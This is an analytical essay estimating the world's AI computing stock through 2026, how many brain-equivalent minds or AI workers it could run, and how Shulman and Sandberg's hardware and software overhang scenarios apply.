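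The cheapest hardware AI Impacts knew of was the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that does many calculations in parallel, at about $3 per billion FLOP/s. If all the money had gone on hardware this cheap, people would have bought between 10^20 and 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s in 2015. AI Impacts assumed that machines last three years, so it multiplied by three to get 3 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

This method can overestimate the total because buyers don't always choose the cheapest chips and, if sales were growing, people bought less in the two earlier years than in 2015. It can also underestimate the total because machines may last longer than three years. AI Impacts guessed that the true figure was lower than its estimate, but by less than a factor of four, so it lowered the bottom of its range to 7.5 × 10^19.

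That was less hardware than the world already seemed to have in 2007. Martin Hilbert and Priscila López inventoried computing technologies in detail and found a total capacity of about 2 × 10^20 instructions per second for that year. AI Impacts treated instructions per second as similar to FLOP/s. The stock had presumably not shrunk since, so AI Impacts raised the bottom of its range to 2 × 10^20.

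The result implied that the stock had grown by between 0% and 25% a year since 2007. Hilbert and López had found annual growth from 1986 to 2007 of 61% for general-purpose computers and 86% for chips designed for particular jobs. Such a sharp slowdown surprised AI Impacts, which could not explain it.

The 2007 figure may overstate the computing power available to run minds. Only about 6 × 10^18 instructions per second came from general-purpose computers, which can run any program. Specialised chips contributed 32 times as much, and much of that may have been useless for running a mind.

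Grace divided this stock by the median brain estimate of 10^18 FLOP/s and got 200 to 1,500 minds, which would have added at most 0.00002% to the world's population of minds. The most favourable combination, the largest estimate of the stock and a brain estimate of only 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, gave about 50 million minds, or roughly 1% of the number of people alive.

Grace compared the median result with the staff that a company such as Facebook could hire for a few hundred million dollars a year. She thought this would be impressive, but "not something overwhelmingly outscaling everything else going on in the world". She also projected that if hardware grew by 25% a year, the median estimate would still give fewer minds than people after fifty years, though she warned readers not to trust projections that long.

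AI Impacts now marks its stock estimate as out of date and says that it may have been wrong even for 2015.

### How the stock has grown

AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023) is a later estimate that covers GPUs and Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, but not ordinary processors. It multiplies each year's spending on GPUs by the FLOP/s a dollar bought that year, then subtracts the capacity of chips that have probably failed. The best guess is 4 × 10^21 FLOP/s, with a range of 1.4 × 10^21 to 7.8 × 10^21.

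The range depends heavily on how long GPUs last. The best guess assumes an average of six years, the low estimate assumes three, and the high estimate assumes that every GPU made since 2010 still exists. As a check, AI Impacts calculated that Google would have needed about 0.01% of this stock to train its language model PaLM in the 64 days it took, which seemed plausible.

The best recent figures come from *AI Chip Sales*, a database by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. It covers dedicated AI chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and measures them in H100-equivalents. Nvidia's H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and has a peak speed of about 2 × 10^15 operations per second. A Google TPU v7 is about 2.3 times as fast, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

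Epoch AI's method, like the one from 2015, starts from money. Nvidia reports its revenue but doesn't consistently say how many chips of each type it sold, so Epoch AI divides the revenue among chip types and uses their prices to estimate the numbers. Epoch AI has much better information than the 2015 method used, including Nvidia's statements about total shipments. Most of its estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5.

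In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put total AI chip sales at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. By May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million by the end of 2025, triple the total a year earlier. Together, those chips could perform 4 × 10^22 operations per second.

Most of the growth since 2015 came from cheaper arithmetic. At the 2015 price of $3 per billion FLOP/s, 4 × 10^22 FLOP/s would have cost $120 trillion, more than the world's annual output. The same capacity from twenty million H100s would cost $500 billion at Epoch AI's price of $25,000 each. Part of the drop comes from counting simpler operations, but after adjusting for that, the price still fell by a factor of about 60.

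AI Impacts rejected a much higher estimate by Vipul Naik, who calculated in 2014 that all the world's computers running at full capacity could perform 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP/s. It objected that maintaining even the lower amount would take about 13% of the world's economic output every year. This was a good argument at 2015 prices, but AI chips alone have since passed 10^22 FLOP/s, while spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of world output.

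### Epoch AI's total for 2026

Growth has slowed since the rush to buy chips after the release of ChatGPT. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by Josh You, gives a rate of 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI says growth may have slowed further, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and the apparent slowdown may only reflect a transition between generations of chips. Nvidia had recently begun shipping its next generation, Rubin, but its accounts for the quarter ending in July 2026 did not yet include those sales.

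The total stock has grown at a similar rate. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over a year. At that rate, the 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 would become about 52 million by the end of 2026.

Estimating from sales gives almost the same total. The stock tripled in 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were new that year. If sales were 2.5 times as large in 2026, they would add about 33 million, for a total of 53 million. Both totals are new extrapolations from Epoch AI's data, not figures it has published. Rounded to 50 million H100-equivalents, the stock would perform 10^23 operations per second.

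A trade report, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026), suggests a higher number. It puts the combined capacity of more than 60 very large data centres at about 12 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, roughly 27% of the AI computing then deployed, which implies a world total of about 44 million. Growth of 2.6-fold a year would have brought total sales to only about 32 million by mid-2026, and some of those chips would not yet have been installed.

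The 12 million probably includes data centres that were still under construction. If the 27% refers only to finished ones, dividing 12 million by it gives too high a total. The extrapolation from sales is therefore more reliable.

| Date | Operations per second | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 2 × 10^20 | General-purpose computers and some specialised chips |
| End of 2015 | 2 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 | All hardware, estimated from spending |
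| Early 2023 | 4 × 10^21 | GPUs and TPUs, mostly in 32-bit arithmetic |
| End of 2025 | 4 × 10^22 | AI chips sold, in 8-bit arithmetic |
| End of 2026 | about 10^23 | AI chips sold, extrapolated from 2025 |

### What the totals count

The rows of this table are not directly comparable, because a chip runs faster when its arithmetic is less precise and uses fewer bits for each number. Peak speed usually doubles when the number of bits halves, according to Epoch AI, so a chip can do about four 8-bit operations in the time it takes to do one 32-bit operation. By this rule, the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could perform about 10^22 operations per second in 32-bit arithmetic. The estimates for 2015 and 2023 probably refer to 32-bit arithmetic or something close to it.

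Epoch AI counts 8-bit operations because AI developers now commonly use them to run models. This also fits Carlsmith's brain estimate, which assumes 8-bit arithmetic is enough. If emulating a brain needed 32-bit arithmetic, the same hardware could run only a quarter as many minds.

The estimates also cover different machines. Adding up Epoch AI's sales figures through March 2023 gives about 400,000 H100-equivalents, or 8 × 10^20 operations per second. AI Impacts' estimate for the same date is five times as high, even though it counts more demanding operations. The gap is probably mainly because AI Impacts included GPUs of every kind, even those in home computers, though Epoch AI's data also miss some older chips because they begin in 2022.

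Personal devices could still add substantially to the total. A reader's comment on AI Impacts' page suggested that the world had about four billion personal computers in 2021, each performing a few trillion FLOP/s. Together, they would perform about 10^22 FLOP/s. The comment's own total is a thousand times too small because the reader later wrote "billion" instead of "trillion". The estimate of 10^22 is probably too high, since many phones and laptops are slower, but it suggests that leaving out personal devices doesn't change the result by a large factor.

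All the recent totals use peak speed, the speed in a chip's specifications. A chip often runs slower in practice because it waits for data from its memory or from other chips. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, proposes an index that accounts for memory and communication as well as arithmetic. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year when its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. Operations per second can therefore be a poor guide to how much AI the chips can run, and in this case they understated the growth.

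Finally, a chip can't run anything until someone installs it. If installation takes three months, about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running then. If it takes six months, Epoch AI calculates that only about 12 million were. With a three-month delay, about 40 million would be running at the end of 2026. Epoch AI does not subtract chips that owners have retired, but this makes little difference because most of the stock is new.

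### The division again

The next table divides the computing stock by five estimates of the brain's computing power. AI Impacts published the range of 200 to 1,500 minds for 2015 and the figure of 50 million. The other numbers are new calculations based on 20 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025 and 50 million for the end of 2026, each running at peak 8-bit speed.

| FLOP/s for one brain | End of 2015 | End of 2025 | End of 2026 |
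|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^13, the lowest Grace used | 7 to 50 million | 1.3 billion | 3.3 billion |
| 10^15, Carlsmith's estimate | 200,000 to 1.5 million | 40 million | 100 million |
| 10^17, the top of Carlsmith's main range | 2,000 to 15,000 | 400,000 | 1 million |
| 10^18, the median Grace used | 200 to 1,500 | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| 10^25, the highest Grace used | less than one | less than one | less than one |

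If the lowest estimate of the brain's computing power is right, the world's hardware could run two artificial minds for every five of the world's roughly 8.3 billion people. Carlsmith's estimate gives one mind for every 83 people, which is more minds than Germany has people. The median estimate gives one for every 83,000. On the highest estimate, a single mind would need five billion H100-equivalents, about a hundred times as many as chipmakers have sold.

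Grace's conclusion about scale therefore needs revising, even using her brain estimate. She compared the result to a project inside a large company, but 100,000 minds would be more like a large company's entire workforce. That still wouldn't outscale everything else in the world, but 100 million minds might, if they all worked on the same problem.

Between 2015 and 2026, the world's stock of computing hardware grew by a factor of about 70 to 500, depending on which end of the 2015 range is right. That is still less than the thousandfold gap between the median and Carlsmith's estimate.

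Uncertainty about the hardware is also much smaller than uncertainty about the brain. The number of minds would fall by a factor of 15, from 100 million to about 7 million on Carlsmith's estimate, if only 40 million H100-equivalents were running, the minds needed 32-bit arithmetic, and the chips achieved a third of their peak speed. Carlsmith's main range for the brain covers a factor of 10,000.

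It is less clear whether Grace's projection still holds. If the stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the median estimate would give as many minds as people in about 12 years. But spending on AI hardware has been growing by about 70% a year, and another 12 years of this would take it from $1 trillion to more than $500 trillion, several times what the world now produces in a year. Hardware alone could therefore provide that many minds quickly only if the economy started to grow much faster. If spending stayed level and chips kept becoming 30% more cost-effective each year, matching the world's population would take around 40 years.

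### Why the mean is so much larger than the median

We could assign a probability to each estimate of the computing power needed to match a brain, then average the results instead of choosing one estimate. The answer depends heavily on how we average. We invented the probabilities in the table below, but centred them on Carlsmith's estimate and covered his main range. We take the world's hardware to perform 10^23 operations per second in total.

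| FLOP/s for one brain | Probability | Number of minds |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10% | 10 billion |
| 10^14 | 20% | 1 billion |
| 10^15 | 40% | 100 million |
| 10^16 | 20% | 10 million |
| 10^17 | 10% | 1 million |

The median number of minds is 100 million. The mean, with each number weighted by its probability, is about 1.2 billion. Four-fifths of the mean comes from the first row, which has only a 10% chance of being right.

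Averaging the brain estimates before dividing would be a mistake. The largest estimate dominates their mean, which is about 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, and dividing the hardware stock by that mean gives only 8 million minds. The same beliefs about the brain can therefore produce an average of 8 million, 100 million or 1.2 billion minds, depending on the averaging method.

The gap between the mean and the median grows very quickly as uncertainty widens. Suppose the brain estimate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The mean number of minds is then the median multiplied by e^(s²/2), where s is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the estimate. If one standard deviation is a factor of ten, s is 2.3 and the mean is 14 times the median. If it is a factor of a hundred, the mean is 40,000 times the median, which would be four trillion minds for a median of 100 million.

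Such a large mean is a poor guide to what would probably happen, because it comes almost entirely from the lowest estimates of the brain's computing power, which have the least evidence behind them. In the invented example, moving 1% of the probability from 10^15 FLOP/s to 10^12 would nearly double the mean, while moving it to 10^21 would hardly change the mean.

The median better answers how many minds the hardware could probably run. The mean would be more relevant if doubling the number of minds always doubled their effect, but that is unlikely in research, where many minds would duplicate each other's work. Even then, anyone using the mean would need to defend the low estimates that produce it.

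### Counting by electricity

Another estimate compares the electricity use of the world's AI chips with that of human brains. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the chips in its database would draw more than 10 gigawatts, about twice the average consumption of New York City. At 20 watts per brain, 10 gigawatts would power 500 million brains.

Running 500 million minds on that power would take hardware as energy-efficient as the brain. Most estimates of the brain's computation imply that nobody has built such hardware. The 15 million H100-equivalents in the January count perform about 3 × 10^22 operations per second, or 3 × 10^12 per joule. On Carlsmith's estimate, they could run 30 million minds, each drawing about 330 watts.

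The comparison reverses if the brain performs only 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. A mind would then need about 10 watts of chip power, half as much as a brain uses, so the chips would already be more energy-efficient than the brain and could run a billion minds instead of 500 million. The two methods give the same answer at about 6 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

These figures leave out cooling and other equipment, which roughly double the power a data centre needs. The total has also risen since January. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that AI computing used tens of gigawatts of electricity in July 2026, comparable to what New York state uses. The brains of everyone alive together use about 170 gigawatts.

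By Carlsmith's estimate, chips would have to become about 17 times as energy-efficient to match the brain, but their efficiency has recently improved much more slowly than sales have grown. Nvidia's B300, which made up most of the computing power the company sold in late 2025, does about 2.5 times as many operations per second as an H100 but draws twice the power (1,400 watts versus 700), so it uses only about a fifth less energy per operation.

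## How much human work can AI do on the same hardware in 2026?

All these populations depend on an estimate of the brain's computation. Another approach, which requires no neuroscience, is to measure how much work existing AI does on a chip and ask how long people would take to do the same work. This bears on premise 3 because it shows how much computation software already uses to do some of the things people do.

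Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token is about three-quarters of a word on average. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens the world's newest Nvidia chips could have produced at the end of 2025. The estimate covers 3.4 million Blackwell chips (the GB200 and GB300), which made up roughly 40% of the computing stock. Epoch AI assumed they all ran Kimi K2.6, a large open model from China, and that each user received at least 35 tokens per second, about the slowest speed people find acceptable.

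### Why memory matters as much as arithmetic

A model answers a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it reads the whole prompt at once and stores intermediate results for every token so that it doesn't have to compute them again. In the second, called decoding, it writes its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it.

Kimi K2.6 has about a trillion weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and uses 32 billion of them for each token. At four bits each, the trillion weights take up 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 GB200 chips can move 576 terabytes per second between its memory and its processors, so it can read all the weights once in about 0.9 milliseconds.

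In prefill, one pass through the weights serves every token in the prompt. Each pass involves so much arithmetic that the processors take longer to do it than the memory takes to supply the weights. In decoding, the rack must read the weights again for every new token, and it does little arithmetic on each pass. Writing a 1,000-token answer takes 1,000 passes, and the processors spend most of that time waiting for data.

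Serving many users together helps, since a single pass can produce the next token for all of them. But the rack must also fetch the stored results from each user's own prompt, and nobody else can share those. For B users who each send 8,000 tokens and get 1,000 back, Epoch AI calculates these times for one rack:

| Stage | Arithmetic | Moving data |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the prompts | 1.0 × B ms | 0.9 + 0.0005 × B ms |
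| Writing the answers | 0.5 × B ms | 868 + 0.5 × B ms |

A well-run system overlaps the two stages, starting on the next prompts while it waits for data. The job then takes as long as the total arithmetic or the total data movement, whichever is longer. With 100 users, the arithmetic takes 0.15 seconds and the data movement takes 0.919 seconds, so the rack produces about 109,000 tokens per second. With 869 users, both take 1.3 seconds and output reaches 667,000 tokens per second. Adding more users after that makes each one wait longer without increasing output.

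Epoch AI also allowed for speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass. This can triple output speed when memory speed is the limit. Epoch AI then compared its calculations with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which seems to have the same design, and found that chips achieved only about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed. Correcting for this lowered its estimate for a GB200 rack from 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000.

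The totals for all 3.4 million chips depend strongly on prompt length. The last column shows each total divided by 35, which is the largest number of answers the chips could write at once.

| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Output tokens per second | Simultaneous streams |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million |

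The first row is close to ordinary use. A length of 25,000 tokens is typical for coding agents, models that carry out programming tasks in many steps, though long coding sessions can run to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI expected capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year, which would give about 50 million to 1.9 billion streams at the end of 2026.

Tests on real machines show the same trade-off between the number of users and the speed each one gets. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) cites results from the industry group MLCommons for Vera Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell. With five requests at a time, the system generated 161 tokens per second for each user and 804 in total. With 1,536 requests, the total rose to nearly 49,000 tokens per second, but each user got 32, and one in ten waited more than nine seconds for the first token.

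Li's index captures differences in memory and communication between chips that a count of brain-equivalents misses. According to Nexithon Technologies, the index rates a GB300 at about 25 times an H100 for running agents, although the GB300 performs only 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second. A GB300 in a group of 72 linked chips has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in a group of eight, though both use the same silicon.

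### Why a stream is not a worker

People think at around 380 words per minute, or about 8 tokens per second, so each of the 570 million streams, at 35 tokens per second, runs about four times as fast. But an AI may need far more tokens than a person to do the same task, so 570 million streams may not do the work of 570 million people.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) gives a way to allow for this. In tests by METR, a group that measures the length of tasks AI can complete, OpenAI's GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. A stream at 35 tokens per second writes 126,000 tokens an hour, so it would need between about 48 minutes and eight hours to do an hour of human work. Combined with the range for prompt length, this means the Blackwell chips could do between 2 million and 700 million hours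 of human work every hour.

Much of what agents process is also repetition rather than new thinking. Downing (2026), in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, reports that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, people used 1.4 trillion tokens and agents used 7.3 trillion, mostly to reread material they had already seen. Nexithon Technologies describes a test by the companies WEKA and Nebius in which 60% of the computation one system spent on reading went to text it had processed earlier in the session. Giving the system extra storage for the old results raised its output 3.7-fold on the same chips.

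A better test would count how many agents the hardware can support while they do realistic work. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, replays recorded sessions of coding agents to find how many the hardware can run per megawatt before they become too slow. This measures how many agents can work at once, but not how much of their work is usable.

### Turning chips into workers

Several people have nevertheless tried to estimate the size of the AI workforce. *Counting AGIs* (2024) quotes an early estimate that OpenAI could run about 300,000 copies of GPT-4 in parallel, each producing ten words per second. Later estimates also try to work out how much labour each copy supplies.

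Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 H100s for running models in 2025, enough to generate about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinking at 380 words per minute for eight hours uses about 240,000 tokens, so if AI tokens were worth as much as human ones, OpenAI's models could do the work of 80 million people. An estimate based on METR's tasks puts a day's work at 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which gives 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods and estimated 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to 300 million.

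In *Compute as People*, the blogger caseymilkweed used prices to estimate how much human work AI could do. In METR's study, about $80 of AI use did the same work as 13 hours of human labour, or roughly $6 per hour of labour. Renting an H100 for an hour cost about twice that, so caseymilkweed concluded that half an hour on an H100 could replace an hour of an expert's time. At that rate, the roughly 4 million H100-equivalents from Nvidia that the world had at the end of 2024 could do the work of 8 million people working at once, a little under 1% of a billion knowledge workers.

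This comparison understates the chips' share, because chips can run all week. A billion people working 40 hours a week average about 240 million hours of work in each hour of the week, so the chips' share would be 3.4%. Prices are also an indirect measure of hardware use, because the price of AI covers the provider's profit and idle machines, and an H100's rental price includes a profit too.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the forecast behind the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress, gives a much more ambitious figure. It projects that the leading AI company will use about 6% of its computing power to run AI researchers. In early 2027, that share would be 400,000 H100-equivalents, running 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second, or about 20 times human thinking speed. Counting only speed, this would equal 6 million human workers.

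Dean calculated the number of copies from memory capacity and memory speed, assuming a specialised chip that he expected companies to have by 2027. Arithmetic speed could limit the number of copies before memory did. His model would have 10 trillion weights and use them all for each token. At two operations per weight, 300,000 copies would need 1.4 × 10^21 operations per second, while 400,000 H100-equivalents have a peak 8-bit speed of only 8 × 10^20. Switching to 4-bit arithmetic would roughly double the peak, but the chips would still have to run at almost 90% of it.

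Two newer estimates cover the whole world. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates 6.8 million AI workers in early 2026. One of its methods starts from the roughly $90 billion a year that customers were paying for AI, so that method measures the labour they were buying, which could be much less than the hardware could supply. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) considers all the chips that manufacturers could make with the memory shipped from 2025 to 2027. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, these chips could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once using the best models. Running nonstop, these agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees.

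| Estimate | Hardware | An hour of human work equals | Working time | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | OpenAI's chips for running models, 2025 | 30,000 tokens (thinking speed) or 100,000 to 1 million (tasks) | 8 hours a day | 7 million |
| caseymilkweed | Nvidia's chips, end of 2024 | half an hour on an H100 | round the clock | 8 million |
| Dean | 6% of one company's chips, early 2027 | 3 minutes of one copy's time | round the clock | 6 million |
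| 01.me | the world, early 2026 | 360,000 tokens | 160 hours a month | 6.8 million |
| Li and Bye | chips from memory shipped 2025–2027 | an hour of one agent's time | nonstop, converted to full-time jobs | 140 to 700 million |

Four of the five results fall between 6 million and 8 million, but this is a coincidence, because caseymilkweed's estimate uses ten times as much hardware as Dean's. If every worker does an eight-hour day, one H100-equivalent supports about 6 workers according to caseymilkweed, 15 according to Epoch AI and 45 according to Dean. The 50 million H100-equivalents of late 2026 would then support 300 million workers at caseymilkweed's ratio, 730 million at Epoch AI's and more than 2 billion at Dean's, though Dean's ratio depends on his predictions about chips and models.

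The choice of model can matter even more. Li and Bye calculated that the same future chips could run about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model, at least eleven times as many as with the best models. Those agents would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees. Cheaper models also keep catching up with older, expensive ones. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Some of this drop comes from cheaper hardware, so it doesn't mean that models need 13 times less computation each year.

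None of these estimates properly accounts for failure. caseymilkweed's price comparison applies to tasks that models can already complete, and Li and Bye count hours regardless of quality. Suppose a model takes half an H100-hour per attempt and succeeds one time in four. Each success then takes two H100-hours on average, and somebody has to spot the three failures. If checking takes a person as long as doing the task, the AI hasn't saved any labour.

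Recent models still often fail at human work. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six of them tasks from its own staff's work, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-scoring models on its index of AI capabilities. None of the six met its standard for an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

### Training compared with a human lifetime

AI looks much less efficient when we compare how much computation it and a brain use to learn. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs roughly 10^24 FLOP by age 30. Training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took an estimated 9.4 × 10^26, nearly a thousand times as much as the brain by age 30.

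| FLOP/s for one brain | FLOP in thirty years | GPT-6 Astra's training, in thirty-year lives |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | about 100,000 |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | about 1,000 |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | about 10 |
| 10^18 | 10^27 | about 1 |

So the model used more computation to learn than a person does, throughout Carlsmith's main range. With the median estimate that Grace used, the two amounts would be about equal.

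The gap in how much language people and AI models learn from is probably larger. Someone who took in 380 words a minute for 16 hours a day would get through about 5 billion tokens in thirty years. Dean guessed that OpenAI generated around 35 trillion tokens, about 7,000 times as many, to help train its early reasoning models. This comparison leaves out what people learn by seeing and doing.

Two reasons suggest the thousandfold gap is not all waste. A child begins with a brain that evolution has shaped, whereas a model usually begins with random weights, so part of its training does what evolution did for people. The model also learns far more subjects and languages than anyone could study in thirty years. Training a model to the level of one programmer, with no knowledge of law or Portuguese, might take much less computation.

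All copies of a model also share one training run. Divided among a million copies, GPT-6 Astra's training comes to about 10^21 FLOP per copy, a thousandth of what a brain performs in thirty years.

### Is AI already as efficient as a brain?

The worker estimates suggest that AI is already near brain efficiency at the work it can do. Half an H100 has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, so caseymilkweed's figure happens to match Carlsmith's estimate for the brain. Epoch AI's 7 million workers imply about 4 × 10^14 operations per second per worker, if the chips run all day and each worker does eight hours. This would make GPT-5 two to three times as efficient as a brain, but the confidence interval for the speed per worker runs from about 10^13 to 7 × 10^15.

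These figures count every operation the chips could perform at peak speed, which is the right measure for working out how many workers the hardware can support. But a comparison of software with the brain should count only the operations the chips actually perform. Epoch AI assumed they would perform about 10^25 a day, roughly an eighth of the peak. On this measure, a worker needs 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s, a twentieth of Carlsmith's estimate.

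In a similar comparison, Epoch AI divided OpenAI's 10^25 FLOP a day by a brain's 10^15 FLOP/s and got about 100,000 workers. It called this around 500 times fewer than its own estimate of 7 million, but 7 million is only about 60 times the unrounded brain-based figure. A brain-equivalent running all day could also work three eight-hour shifts, which reduces the gap to about 20 times.

Whether AI workers are more efficient than brains depends on how much computation a brain is estimated to need. An AI worker's hardware is 40 to 100 times as fast as a brain if the brain needs only 10^13 FLOP/s, but AI workers are already 100 to 250 times more efficient if it needs 10^17. Newer chips could improve their efficiency. By Li's index, a GB300 supports ten times as much agent work as an H100 per FLOP/s of peak speed, so caseymilkweed's worker might need only 10^14 FLOP/s on the latest hardware.

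AI still uses more energy than a brain for this work. Half an H100 draws about 350 watts, or 17 times the brain's 20 watts, not counting cooling. Epoch AI's estimate implies about 140 watts per worker, or 7 times the brain's power, also without cooling. Unlike a comparison of computation, this comparison doesn't depend on how many FLOP/s the brain performs.

A single efficiency ratio is misleading, though, because AI's skills are so uneven. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 can translate a text using far fewer tokens than a person would need at normal thinking speed, but that in 2025 people could do many tasks that AI couldn't, however much computation it used. An average over the tasks AI completes leaves out the ones it can't do, which may be the ones that delay a research project. If AI does 90% of a job instantly but a person must still do the other 10% at the old speed, the job gets done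 ten times faster, and adding more copies of the AI won't speed it up further.

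## Could all that hardware be switched to human-level AI at once?

Shulman and Sandberg (2010) argued in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* that the amount of hardware available when the first human-level AI arrived would depend on what had delayed the AI. They started from a forecast by Moravec and others that cheap hardware as fast as the brain would arrive within a few decades, and that human-level software would probably follow within another two decades. Critics usually replied that people could have fast hardware without knowing how to write the software.

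Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, took this reply seriously. Since 1970, hardware had improved a billionfold and the number of people in computer science had grown 20-fold, but AI had improved much less. Faster machines had helped with chess, text processing and computer vision, though better software often helped more. Sandberg suspected that progress in AI depended on rare insights and on experiments that researchers had to do one after another. If so, 10,000 people working for one year probably couldn't match 1,000 people working for ten.

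Suppose first that hardware is the last obstacle, so researchers know how to write the program before anyone can afford to run it. Human-level AI then appears as soon as some project can afford a big enough machine, which leaves that project little computing power for a second copy. After that, the number of AIs can grow only as fast as chips become cheaper or more plentiful.

Now suppose software is the last obstacle. Chips keep improving while researchers look for the missing ideas, so when the software is ready, developers have far more hardware than one mind needs. They can immediately run many copies, or run a few copies very fast. If the hardware they could afford grew 2.6-fold a year, as the world's stock of AI chips recently has, then after a ten-year wait for the software they could run about 14,000 times as many copies.

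Sandberg concluded that people who are optimistic about software should expect human-level AI early, followed by growth that at first only keeps pace with hardware, while pessimists should expect it late, followed by a very sharp intelligence explosion. He thought a late but gradual explosion was hard to argue for coherently.

The claim about early arrival is weaker for AI that has to be trained. Sandberg expected the first human-level AI to use most of its makers' hardware just to run. But a company that could barely afford to train a model could run thousands of copies of it as soon as training finished, so early arrival could be quite sudden.

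Even if human-level AI arrived late, hardware might switch to it gradually, because the first program might be very inefficient. If hardware were a million times faster than a brain but the program needed a million times as much computation as a brain, its makers could still run only one copy. The software might also arrive in stages instead of through one final insight. Companies would then use their chips for weaker AI first, and human-level AI would replace systems that were already doing much of the work.

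### Which case does 2026 resemble?

Leading models in 2026 take an enormous amount of hardware to build but little to run, so neither case fits them exactly. The table shows how many copies of a human-level AI could run at peak speed on the chips OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, and on the roughly 40 million H100-equivalents likely to be running worldwide at the end of 2026.

| Operations per second for one copy | Copies on OpenAI's chips, end of 2025 | Copies worldwide, end of 2026 |
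|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 3.5 million | 80 million |
| 10^18 | 3,500 | 80,000 |
| 10^21 | 3 | 80 |

The bottom row would be Shulman and Sandberg's hardware-limited case, and the top row their software-limited one. Existing models suggest something close to the top row, since caseymilkweed and Epoch AI both estimated that an AI worker needs about 10^15 operations per second or less. But those estimates cover only work that AI can already do, and the remaining work might require much larger models or far more tokens per task.

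Training a single model doesn't use up a leading developer's hardware either. At a third of peak speed, the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could perform as many operations in about nine days as GPT-6 Astra's training required, or in nineteen days if the training used 16-bit arithmetic. OpenAI couldn't easily link all of those chips for one training run, but it would have that much computing power for running the finished model.

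Unlike in the software-limited case, where hardware piles up while AI researchers are stuck, companies bought most of this hardware because AI was improving. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's AI-related sales grew more than fourfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT.

Chip supply could also limit developers more as they expand. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each further tenfold increase in a developer's computing power adds about a year to lead times. If the earlier trend continued, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it until about 2035. A company that developed human-level AI during that period might have to take chips from other uses, because it couldn't quickly buy enough new ones.

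### Who has the chips?

The five developers with the most computing power were using about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, according to the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The table's last column compares each estimate with the 16 million running worldwide, a figure that assumes installation takes three months.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% confidence interval | Share of world total |
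|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |

Together, the five used about 38% of the world's running AI chips. If installation takes six months, the share rises to 51%. In May 2026, Epoch AI concluded that these developers probably used less than half. That still seems right unless installation is slow.

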